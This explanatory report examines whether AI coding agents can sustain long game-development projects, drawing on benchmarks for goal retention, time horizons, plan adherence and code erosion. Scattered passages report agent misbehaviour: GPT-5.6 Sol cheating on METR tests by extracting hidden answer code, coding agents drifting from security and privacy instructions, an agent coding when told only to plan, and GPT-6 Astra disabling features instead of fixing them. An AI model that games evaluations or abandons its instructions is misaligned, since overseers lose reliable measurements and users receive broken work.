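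The word-for-word record in Woolford and Suzuki's experiment also keeps earlier material available to the agent. The record omits the private reasoning in which the agent first stated its decision. Even when the researchers blocked the search tool from that reasoning, the agent kept its decision in 40 of 70 runs, so its visible messages and actions contained enough clues.

Developers have begun to build such memory into agents. *StateHarness* (2026) describes a harness that keeps a short brief on the current problem and recent events, and shows it to the agent again if the agent hasn't consulted it for a while. OpenAI similarly lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes across context windows in Codex and search earlier ones. The company acknowledges that ordinary compaction can leave out why a fix failed. These features address the right problem, but no controlled results yet show how much they help with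 a long game project.

### Do agents forget the game?

The Arena offers a more direct test. Bai and colleagues went back through the logs of finished builds and divided each run into quarters. From each quarter they drew up to eight operations at random, such as editing a file or running a command, for a total of about 8% of all operations. An AI reviewer then judged whether each one still served the task, including any changes approved along the way. The researchers call the result goal retention:

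goal retention = aligned operations / (aligned operations + deviating operations)

The formula leaves out unclear cases and gives more weight to samples from longer quarters. The first four columns below cover only the largest tasks, where forgetting should be most likely.

| Agent | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter | Whole run, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
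| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.5% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 96.2% | 96.1% |

GLM-5.3 scored 100% over whole runs, both on all tasks and on the largest. Kimi K3 was the only agent with a noticeable dip, and it came at the start, before the agent had much history to forget. Most of its deviations broke rules about how to work, such as coding when told only to plan. Excluding these violations raises its overall score from 96.1% to 99.3%.

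Goal retention didn't fall towards the end of a run, as it should have if agents forgot the game as their histories grew. Differences in retention also don't explain which games turned out well. GLM-5.3 had a perfect retention score, but its games did worst on the functional tests.

This is good evidence that agents don't start building a kart racer and end up working on something else. It is much weaker evidence that they remember details, because goal retention only measures whether the agent is working on the right thing. If the agent forgot that the character can hold only one dash charge and drew a counter with two icons, the reviewer would still count the operation as aligned, since drawing the counter serves the task.

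The sample can also miss a bad operation. If an agent rewrites the save code and leaves out the dash charges, the reviewer has about a 92% chance of never examining that edit. Averaging over many builds fairly estimates how common deviations are, but a single rare mistake can make a game fail.

The reviewers were Codex agents, and two of the four agents they judged also ran in Codex. A second reviewer checked a fifth of the sample and agreed with the first in 92.3% of cases. That sounds better than it is, because almost every operation was aligned and two careless reviewers would also agree most of the time. A standard correction for chance is

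κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here κ was 0.443, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement.

The sample also excludes builds that were never finished, where an agent is most likely to have lost track of the project. The Arena tested no Claude models, so its results may not apply to them. The agents it tested had a written specification, sub-agents and a running record of progress, which would all have helped them stay on task. A model without these aids, working from one long history, might do worse.

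### Goal drift

Earlier research gave more reason to expect agents to lose track of their goals. *Technical Report* (2025), by Arike and colleagues, studied goal drift, which is agents' tendency to move away from their original goal over time. The agents worked through more than 100,000 tokens while the simulated environment pushed them towards competing goals. All of them drifted to some degree, and they became more likely to repeat patterns from their own history as that history grew.

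Newer models resist such pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents had to maximise profits for an imaginary hedge fund, and they usually kept to that goal when the researchers tried to distract them. But when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too.

Coding agents can also drift from their instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, from the same month, tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 with instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The agents broke their instructions more often as the work went on, especially when the surrounding material contained arguments for the opposing value.

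These findings don't contradict the Arena results, because nothing in the Arena gave the agents a reason to change their goals. A specification for a kart racer, for example, contains no argument for building a different game. A commercial project has more conflicting demands, such as a producer who wants an easier game and a designer who wants a harder one. Nobody has measured goal retention under those conditions.

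Judging operations one at a time could also miss slow changes. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as the gradual result of actions that each seem reasonable. An agent building a quiet exploration game might add a guard, then a weapon to deal with the guard, then more guards to make the weapon useful. A reviewer could approve every step even though together they turn the project into a shooting game.

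## Can agents plan a long project and carry the plan out?

Agents that build games follow their own plans closely, even in builds of a thousand steps or more. They have more trouble getting every step right, because a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long job. It is harder to judge whether the plans are good, since most tests score only the finished game.

### How small errors add up

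Suppose a job has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result. If the steps don't affect each other,

chance of success = pⁿ

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

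To find the job length H at which success falls to one half, set p to the power H equal to 1/2 and take logarithms of both sides:

H = ln(1/2) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

The approximation works when p is close to 1. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a general version of this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a one-step test, but it lets an agent complete a job ten times as long with the same chance of success.

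GPT-6 Astra's median build in 3D GameDev Arena took 1,044 model calls. To have an even chance of finishing a build that long without lasting damage, it could leave a mistake unrepaired in only about one call in 1,500. But a game can be playable with some mistakes. Players can still finish a level if one icon on the dash counter never lights up, for example, so the formula is a better guide to the chance of a flawless game than to the average score of a flawed one.

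The assumption that steps are independent also fails, and p varies because drawing a menu is easier than getting collisions right. Mistakes make later steps harder. For example, an agent that stores the number of dash charges in two places has to remember both whenever it changes either. A playtest can also reveal a fault from 200 steps earlier, so that the agent has to undo much of what it has built since.

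### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. The plan was a sequence of these words. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A model could still go wrong by looking up the wrong number or adding incorrectly.

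All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of its attempts to contain a mistake, so its accuracy must have fallen as the turns went on.

Sinha and colleagues considered whether accuracy fell because the growing history distracted the model or because the model imitated earlier mistakes in that history. To separate these explanations, they replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning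 and suggest that it comes from the way models learn to predict text, because a history full of errors makes another error a likely continuation.

Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem. The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning couldn't manage more than six.

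The agents in the Arena all ran at their harness's highest reasoning setting, so they may no longer copy their own errors in this way. But their later work can still depend on faulty code. If an agent writes a bad collision function in the first hour, every level it tests in the third hour uses that function, however carefully it reasons by then. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs, which offer many possible actions and often more than one correct plan.

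### The length of tasks that agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers run an agent several times on each task and fit a curve that predicts its success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, because agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete.

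The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the following figures from METR's data file. The last column shows what the 80% horizon would be if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, which is 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5).

| Model and release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
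| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 1.1 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 0.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours |

The 80% column is more relevant to a studio that wants to hand over work without checking it, though an 80% success rate still means one failure in five.

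The length of tasks that agents can finish has kept growing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with METR's original estimate of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

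These numbers are much less precise than they look. When METR (2026) expanded its tests in January, 31 of the tasks were at least eight hours long, but the researchers had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The estimates also depend on the curve fitted to the results. In a March note, METR (2026) changed that model's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the results strictly better, it lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve fell more steeply without a few failures on easy tasks.

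Cheating can distort the results even more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, about 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these estimates reliable.

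The same proportional gain in task length may also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

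A horizon of a working week doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra can build whatever a game developer builds in a week. METR's main set consists mostly of self-contained programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks whose success a computer can check. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole. In the Arena, where a game has many requirements, including some about the player's experience, GPT-6 Astra missed about 40% of the functional points.

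### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Very long projects are more realistic than pⁿ implies if an agent's risk of failure falls the longer it has worked without failing, and less realistic if that risk grows. Researchers have tried to determine from METR's data how the risk changes, with conflicting results.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the risk is constant for each minute of human working time. This is the same idea as pⁿ, with minutes in place of steps. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

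chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible formula that engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

chance of success = e^−(t/s)^κ

Here s sets the time scale and κ shows how the risk changes: it is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for people, which suggested that people who get through the first few minutes of a task seldom fail later. These results convinced Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. All five 80% horizons in the table are shorter than a constant risk predicts, which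 also suggests that the risk falls over time.

But differences in task difficulty can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent attempts equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a 1% chance of failing at each step of an easy task and a 20% chance at each step of a hard one. About 10.5% of runs fail at the first step. By the eleventh step, most runs on hard tasks have already failed, so only about 3% of the remaining runs fail there. The average failure rate has fallen by more than two thirds, even though the rate for each task has stayed the same.

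*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's success curves cannot distinguish these cases. A fitted κ below 1 is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. In a simulation where the risk stayed constant within each task but the tasks differed in difficulty, Zhao's fit gave κ = 0.53. Hamilton's figure for people has the same weakness, and people also differ in skill.

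METR's repeated runs show large differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each run were a coin toss, six runs of the same task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Trying again is therefore unlikely to fix many failures.

Zhao also tested directly whether early steps are equally reliable in short and long tasks. Each task was a chain of small sums in which every answer fed into the next. Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 chains eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. The first 24 steps were identical, but the model got all of them right in 87% of runs when the task ended there and in 72% when it continued. The gap was 31.5 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, which was tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in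 the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect in both models.

An agent's error rate depends on the length of the job, so measuring p on short tasks and raising it to a higher power does not reliably predict the outcome of a long project. The tested models were small and did arithmetic, and the effect may be weaker in the models that build games. Still, the result gives developers a reason to divide a project into parts and show the agent only what it needs for each.

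### Blueprints, subtasks and teams of agents

A blueprint describes how to build the game that a design document specifies. For the hypothetical platformer, it might put the maximum number of charges in one shared file that the movement code, counter and save system all read. It would also set the order of work, so the agent settles the length of the jump and dash before it draws any levels.

With a blueprint, an agent can divide the work into subtasks and give some to other agents. A sub-agent that makes the charge counter needs to know where to find the number of charges and how the icons should look, but not the history of work on the cave level. Its shorter history leaves less to distract it, and several sub-agents can work at once.

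Dividing the work creates a different risk, because the parts have to fit together. If the blueprint leaves out the shared file, one sub-agent may store the maximum in the movement code and another in the counter. Both subtasks pass their own tests, but the game breaks when a designer changes only one of the numbers. Seventeen subtasks, the median for GPT-6 Astra in the Arena, form 136 possible pairs. In most pairs, neither subtask affects the other, but the blueprint has to identify the pairs where one does.

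All four agents in the Arena planned each game before building it. According to Bai and colleagues, a lead agent first wrote a blueprint for the mechanics, controls, organisation of the game's state and sources of 3D models. An execution agent then built the game with the help of sub-agents and tested it in a browser until it judged that the game met all the criteria.

Dividing the work into more subtasks did not reliably produce better games. GLM-5.3 used the most subtasks, with a median of 25, and scored worst on the functional tests. Kimi K3 used the fewest, with a median of 7, and did worst in the player votes. The two Codex agents were in between, at 17 and 18.5, and players preferred their games. Bai and colleagues link Kimi K3's long build times to how little it divided its work, which is plausible because its histories were longer. But the four agents used different models and harnesses,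 so comparing them can't show how much division is best. The Arena also didn't include a version without a blueprint, so its results don't show how much the blueprint helped.

Developers have built specialised systems around the same ideas. In GameGPT (2023), several agents collaborate on a game. DreamGarden (2025) assists a designer by developing a game from a single prompt. Bai and colleagues group it with other systems that build 3D games in Unity or Unreal Engine, and they place OpenGame (2026) among the coding agents that test a game through its graphical interface. If such a system makes better games than an ordinary agent, the improvement could come from its planning, tools or tests, or from its use of more tokens. To isolate the benefit of a team, researchers would have to run the same model as a team of agents and as a single agent, with the same tools and total number of tokens.

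### Do agents follow their plans?

Bai and colleagues measured plan adherence in the same sample of operations they used for goal retention, which is how often an agent's work still served the task. An AI reviewer judged whether each operation followed the plan the agent had made before it started coding.

On the largest tasks, GPT-6 Astra followed its plan in every sampled operation. Kimi K3 did too until the last quarter of the run, when its rate fell to 98.6%. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate fell the most, from 100% in the first half to 96.2% in the third quarter and 91.4% in the last.

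This decline is less serious than it looks, because GPT-6.1 Sol's goal retention stayed at 100% and nearly all of its off-plan work still served the game. The agent had added most of this work to the project, with approval, after writing the plan. The approval did not come from a human designer, since the Arena's pipeline runs automatically. Players rated the games of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra almost equally, so there is no sign that the extra flexibility helped or hurt.

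High adherence is also easier to achieve with a vague plan. Almost any combat code follows the plan "build the combat system and improve it", but adding a fourth enemy deviates from a plan that specifies three enemies with exact attack times. Adherence doesn't measure how detailed or how good a plan was, so an agent can score high by following a bad one.

### Why a game's plan has to change

Some parts of a plan should hold throughout the project. If the character can carry dash charges, for example, the save file has to record them, and an agent can work this out before anyone plays. But it can't predict how many crystals will make a charge feel precious. A designer can only guess, play and adjust, which is why Hunicke and colleagues end their account of game design with tuning.

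Playtesting can also show that larger decisions were wrong. Suppose the blueprint calls for twenty levels built around a two-dash chasm, but the first playtest shows that players enjoy chaining short dashes and find the chasm tedious. An agent that builds all twenty levels anyway will score 100% for adherence to the blueprint, but the game will be dull. It would do better to build one level and have someone play it before planning the other nineteen.

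A good plan therefore separates the decisions that other parts of the game depend on, such as the length of the dash, from those that should wait for a playtest, such as the number of crystals in one cave.

Choosing the right change also takes judgement, and METR reported in its November update that agents were weaker there. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a game is different from designing a test of AI systems, but it also requires deciding what is worth building when no program can check the answer. Willison's *Battle Drones* is a more encouraging case, because Claude Opus 5.5 chose the changes that made the game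 fun after he had told it little more than that it wasn't.

### Bad plans or bad execution?

When an agent delivers a broken game, the cause may be an unworkable plan or a mistake in carrying out a good one, and it is often impossible to tell which from the finished game. For example, if the counter and the movement code use different numbers of charges, the plan may have omitted the shared value, or it may have included the value and a sub-agent ignored it.

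Sinha and colleagues separated planning from execution by giving models a complete and correct plan for adding up numbers. The models still made mistakes, so execution can fail even when the plan is sound. Because the models didn't have to plan, the experiment can't show how often bad planning causes failures in a game.

SWE-Game comes closer, because it tested Claude Opus 5 both with a finished design document and with one the model had to write itself. The model scored about nine points higher with the finished document, so better design planning might raise its score by roughly that much. Even with the finished document, it fell about 40 points short of a perfect score. Some of that shortfall could also come from poor planning, because a design document doesn't cover how to organise the code or what to build first.

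Swapping blueprints between agents would give a more direct answer. If Kimi K3 built much better games from GPT-6 Astra's blueprints than from its own, the problem would be in its planning. If its games were just as good either way, the problem would be in its building and testing. The Arena already separates planning from execution, so it could support this, but in the published runs each model carried out its own blueprint.

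## What happens when an agent keeps changing the same game?

The best agents can complete most of each request when given six in a row for an existing game. In other kinds of software, agents' code gets more tangled as they extend it, and their new features fail more often. Games may decline in the same way, but no published test has measured a game after every change in a long series.

### Why later changes are harder

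An agent can organise the code however it likes at the start of a project, but then has to work with the structure it chose. Each new feature can also interfere with the existing ones. Ten features form 45 pairs that could conflict, and an eleventh adds ten more.

Two later requests for the hypothetical platformer show how a shortcut can create more work. The character can hold two dash charges, and the user asks for a hidden amulet that raises the limit to three. The quickest solution is a condition in the movement code that allows three charges if the player has the amulet. The on-screen counter and the code that refills the charges after a fall then need the same condition, and the save file has to record the amulet. The levels need checking too, because three dashes carry the character 15 tiles, which may be enough to cross a gap that the designer deliberately made too wide for two.

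Suppose the agent gets all of this right, and the user then asks for a second player. All three conditions were written for one player, so the agent has to find and change each of them. If it misses the one in the refill code, the second character comes back from every fall with the first character's limit. The agent could have avoided this by storing a separate limit for each character when it added the amulet. Both ways of adding the amulet would have passed the same tests at the time, so the agent had no warning that one would cause trouble later.

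### Six requests in a row

GameOpt, part of GameXpert-Bench, tests agents on successive changes to 17 JavaScript games. Chen and colleagues took the games from earlier projects in which people had worked with agents, and chose a playable version of each as the starting point. The games range from 2 to 49 files. Each has six requests in a fixed order, one each about gameplay, level design, balance, art, interface and audio. The researchers kept the original users' requests where they could, and a language model wrote the rest to address weaknesses in the starting version. The agent sees one request at a time and always continues from its own last version.

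For a street racing game, the second request is to stop cars from driving through walls, the third is to make the invisible walls easier to see, and the fourth is to add more maps. The new maps should also have solid walls and visible boundaries, even though the fourth request doesn't mention them.

Requests can also conflict. In a card game, the first request is for a final boss with about 200 to 300 health, and the third is a complaint that the boss has too much. An agent that chose 300 can reduce it to 220 and satisfy both requests, but an agent that chose 200 can reduce it only slightly without violating the first.

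An evaluator judges the game only after the sixth request, using 701 pass-or-fail criteria in total. Of these, 392 cover what the user asked for, 212 cover edge cases and how well the change fits the rest of the game, and 97 check for regressions. In an arena combat game, for example, the third request asks for sounds for buttons, weapons and explosions. One criterion requires a limit on how often rapid fire can trigger a sound. A regression check tests whether hits, kills and purchases still make their old sounds, and the game loses two points if they don't.

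The criteria don't count equally:

weight = p × (1 − p)²

Here p is the share of attempts by all models that passed the criterion. A criterion that a third of attempts passed has a weight of 0.148, about 16 times the weight of one that nine in ten attempts passed. Criteria that all attempts or none passed have zero weight. A score of 90 therefore doesn't mean that an agent met 90% of the criteria.

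| Model | Overall | Gameplay | Levels | Balance | Art | Interface | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.0 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 80.8 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 80.9 | 95.8 | 90.3 | 96.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 82.8 | 89.7 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 67.8 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.5 | 75.3 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
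| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.4 | 87.7 | 83.6 | 89.4 | 79.6 | 66.8 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2 | 70.5 | 67.0 | 86.4 | 66.5 | 78.7 | 83.7 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 35.9 | 46.8 | 32.6 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 32.8 | 49.0 |
| Average of all 15 models | 72.0 | 73.5 | 66.4 | 66.1 | 72.0 | 74.5 | 82.0 |

Claude Opus 5 led with 93.96, and the median was 74.24. Balance and level design had the lowest averages, possibly because changes to either tend to affect the whole game. In the racing game, making one car faster makes the other five less attractive, whereas a new crash sound can be added without affecting how anything else plays. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

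Newer models are not clearly better at balance. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.4, higher than both its successors in the table. The perfect score for art should be read with some caution, because a few criteria use the presence of suitable code as a stand-in for qualities such as visual coherence or game feel.

The researchers ran the whole test three times. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score varied by 0.13 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's varied by 36.12, so a single attempt is weak evidence of how well some models handle a series of changes.

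The models seem to have lost few points to regressions. Each model's overall score is within 1.3 points of the plain average of its six subject scores, which include no penalties. But there is only about one regression check per request, and the racing game has none, so agents could have broken many things without losing points. Judging only the final game also hides when a fault appeared. If cars can drive through walls at the end, the agent may never have fixed the problem, or may have fixed it in the second round and broken it again in the fourth.

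### Does the work get worse with each request?

The average scores fell until the third request and then recovered.

| Request | Average score | Most common subject | Average expected from the subjects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 77.3 | Gameplay, in 10 of 17 games | 72.8 |
| Second | 73.5 | Level design, in 10 | 68.5 |
| Third | 63.9 | Balance, in 11 | 68.6 |
| Fourth | 65.5 | Art, in 9 | 70.7 |
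| Fifth | 81.3 | Interface, in 9 | 72.0 |
| Sixth | 82.0 | Audio, in all 17 | 82.0 |

No model had its lowest score on the first, fifth or sixth request, so these results show no steady decline. They don't rule one out either, because the order of the requests is tied to their subjects. The last column roughly estimates what the averages would be if every request earned the average score for its subject. Those figures also dip in the middle and peak at the end, so the subjects could account for part of the pattern. The estimate can't confirm this, because the subject averages come from the same runs. Audio always came last, so these results can't show whether agents would have done better or worse on it at the start.

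Judging only the final game could also hide a real decline. Any of the five later rounds of changes could break the work on the first request. The work on the sixth can't be broken this way, but it has to fit into code that five earlier rounds have altered. These effects lower the scores at opposite ends of the series, so they could cancel out. To measure a decline, researchers would have to vary the order of the subjects and test the game after every request.

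A single mistake can also make all six rounds of work unusable. Chen and colleagues compared two models' versions of a game in which the first request was to redesign the interface. Kimi K3's version worked from the selection screen to the results. MiniMax-M3 also wrote the new styling but left out the tag that closes it. The browser therefore treated the rest of the page as styling, never ran the main script and showed a blank screen. The code for the other requests was there, but players couldn't reach it. If each request had been made on a separate copy of the game, the missing tag would have spoiled only one of the six copies.

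### Size and structure of the code

Code also tends to accumulate. In the real projects that Chen and colleagues studied, the amount of source code never fell as people asked for fixes and improvements. Growth alone isn't a fault, since a bigger game needs more code, but it gives the agent more to search and more places it can forget to update.

In 3D GameDev Arena, the two agents that players preferred left by far the least code, with medians under 3,000 lines. The less popular agents also wrote files at least twice as long. Bai and colleagues suggest that large files make it harder for an agent to keep track of information shared by several parts of the game, so that later edits break earlier features. The amulet conditions are a small example of how this could happen.

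The link between shorter code and more votes is a correlation among four configurations. The researchers measured the length of the code and the players' votes, but they didn't count how often an edit broke an earlier feature. A model that is good at making games may also write concisely. The preferred agents also tested the running game more, which could explain the votes on its own. The pattern has an exception too, since GLM-5.3 wrote nearly twice as much code as Kimi K3 but did better in the votes.

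### Code quality over repeated changes

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeated changes more directly, using ordinary software rather than games. It gave agents 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. One problem is to write a tool for searching source code. The first stage covers only Python files, and the second adds two more programming languages. Later stages add pattern matching and automatic fixes, and the last adds another three languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the tool has to rework it at the second stage and again at the last.

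The agent always continues from its own code, but each stage begins in a new conversation, so it has to work out its earlier decisions from the code.

No agent got through a whole problem without failing a test. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test, including those from earlier stages, in 14.8% of its stages. It passed all the tests for new work in 28.1% of stages, but in nearly half of those, an older requirement failed. Some of these failures were regressions, while others came from features that had never worked.

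Across the models, the share of stages that passed the core-function tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost of a stage more than doubled. Later stages may be inherently harder, so inherited code doesn't necessarily explain the whole decline.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the state of the code. Programmers divide code into functions, which are named blocks that each do a particular job. When agents needed new behaviour, they tended to squeeze it into functions that were already complicated. The researchers call the result structural erosion and calculate it as follows:

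mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, roughly the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. Suppose a game has one movement function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each. The movement function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160, and the small ones add up to another 160, so erosion is 160/320, or 50%. If the agent then handles a new request by adding nine decisions and 44 lines to the movement function, the function's mass rises to 25 × √144 = 300 and erosion rises to 300/460, or 65%.

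Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, rose in 75.5%. In one problem, a function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, partly because the agent repeated almost the same code for each of seven settings.

People's code also deteriorates, but less often. The researchers examined the histories of 473 public Python projects and found that erosion rose in 53% of them. Average erosion was 0.34 in the latest versions of those projects and 0.68 in the agents' code. The comparison is loose, because the agents wrote command-line tools and similar programs from scratch, while many of the public projects were large and mature.

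The researchers then tested whether better instructions would help. They listed kinds of bad code to avoid in one version of the prompt, and told the agent to write a plan first in another.

| Instructions to GPT-5.5 | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| Avoid the listed kinds of bad code | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| Write a plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

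Both prompts produced tidier code, but fewer stages passed all the tests. For GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, correctness either stayed the same or fell by up to about three percentage points. The code started out better but usually still deteriorated at a similar rate.

These results weaken the case that the Codex agents' games were better because their code was short and tidy. Structure may still matter, since its benefits could take more than eight stages to appear. A studio may change a game hundreds of times, and the problems caused by poor structure could keep growing long after a test like this would end.

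Agents also struggle when they have to make many changes at once. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham et al., 2025) gave agents the release notes for a new version of an established Python project and asked them to make all the changes. The 48 tasks involve an average of 21 files each, and a solution must pass every test, including an average of 793 that check existing behaviour. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of the tasks, compared with 72.8% in an older benchmark of mostly single-issue tasks.

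Every SWE-EVO task is one large update to code that people wrote, so the result doesn't show that an agent's own work gets worse over time. The same result could occur even if the changes didn't interfere with each other. If a release contained five independent changes and the agent had a 72.8% chance of getting each one right, it would get all five right only about 20% of the time. Tasks with more changes do seem to be harder. The tasks that no agent solved combined an average of 14.8 separately submitted changes, compared with 1.7 for the easiest.

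The harness made a large difference in this test as well. Le and colleagues report that GLM-4.7 scored 39.6% in one harness and 4.2% in another. The 39.6% is higher than GPT-5.4's 25%, which they describe as the best result.

### Games that agents maintain

Several developers have kept agents working on one game for weeks or months, with encouraging results. Willison's *Battle Drones* still worked after some drastic changes. The agents made it 3D in version 5, added randomly generated maps in version 11, and in version 12 let people on two nearby devices play together by having the devices exchange sounds. Willison can report that the game plays well, but not how tangled its code has become, because he doesn't look at the code of such games.

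*From one Claude Code session to a team of agents* (Corwin, 2026) describes about a year of work on a game called *SeaCat*. Corwin began by spending an hour a night with an agent, trying to get a single feature to work. By November 2026, a team of agents was working around the clock on several computers and completing about eight sets of changes a day. Corwin then spent his hour playing the updated game.

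The most ambitious example is *Spawn*, a multiplayer online world that players can change by asking for things. In the *agentic-engineering* section of his blog, Willison (2026) relays an account by Jacob Sansbury, one of the people building it. Willison tried the game for a few minutes and got a castle, then a dragon he could ride around it.

According to Sansbury, agents change the live game themselves and release a new version every hour. About 60% of their work begins with an error, a bug report, something odd in the logs or a feature request. The in-game assistant can file a bug report when a player runs into a problem, and another agent decides whether to fix it. The player usually gets the fix within an hour. If a change breaks something, the system can undo it in 30 seconds.

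Many players try each new version of *Spawn*, and the agents can quickly reverse their mistakes, so the game doesn't need every change to be correct. Frequent releases may also help because each one contains fewer changes, which makes the cause of a new fault easier to find. Sansbury adds that an agent can keep track of only a few hours of work, so releasing more often than that helps it stay coherent.

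The agents use more than $3 million of tokens a month, about 30 times the company's payroll. Sansbury says that Claude Fable 5 and then Fable 5.1 made this way of working possible, and that Claude Opus 5.5 isn't quite good enough for it. Opus 5.5 made many of the new games that people praised in October, so if he is right, making a good game from a prompt is easier for a model than maintaining a live one without supervision.

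One of his examples shows how an agent can fulfil a request but ruin the product. The team asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review, and everything stopped working. The agent had switched off the insecure features and left a note to turn them on again once the fixes were done.

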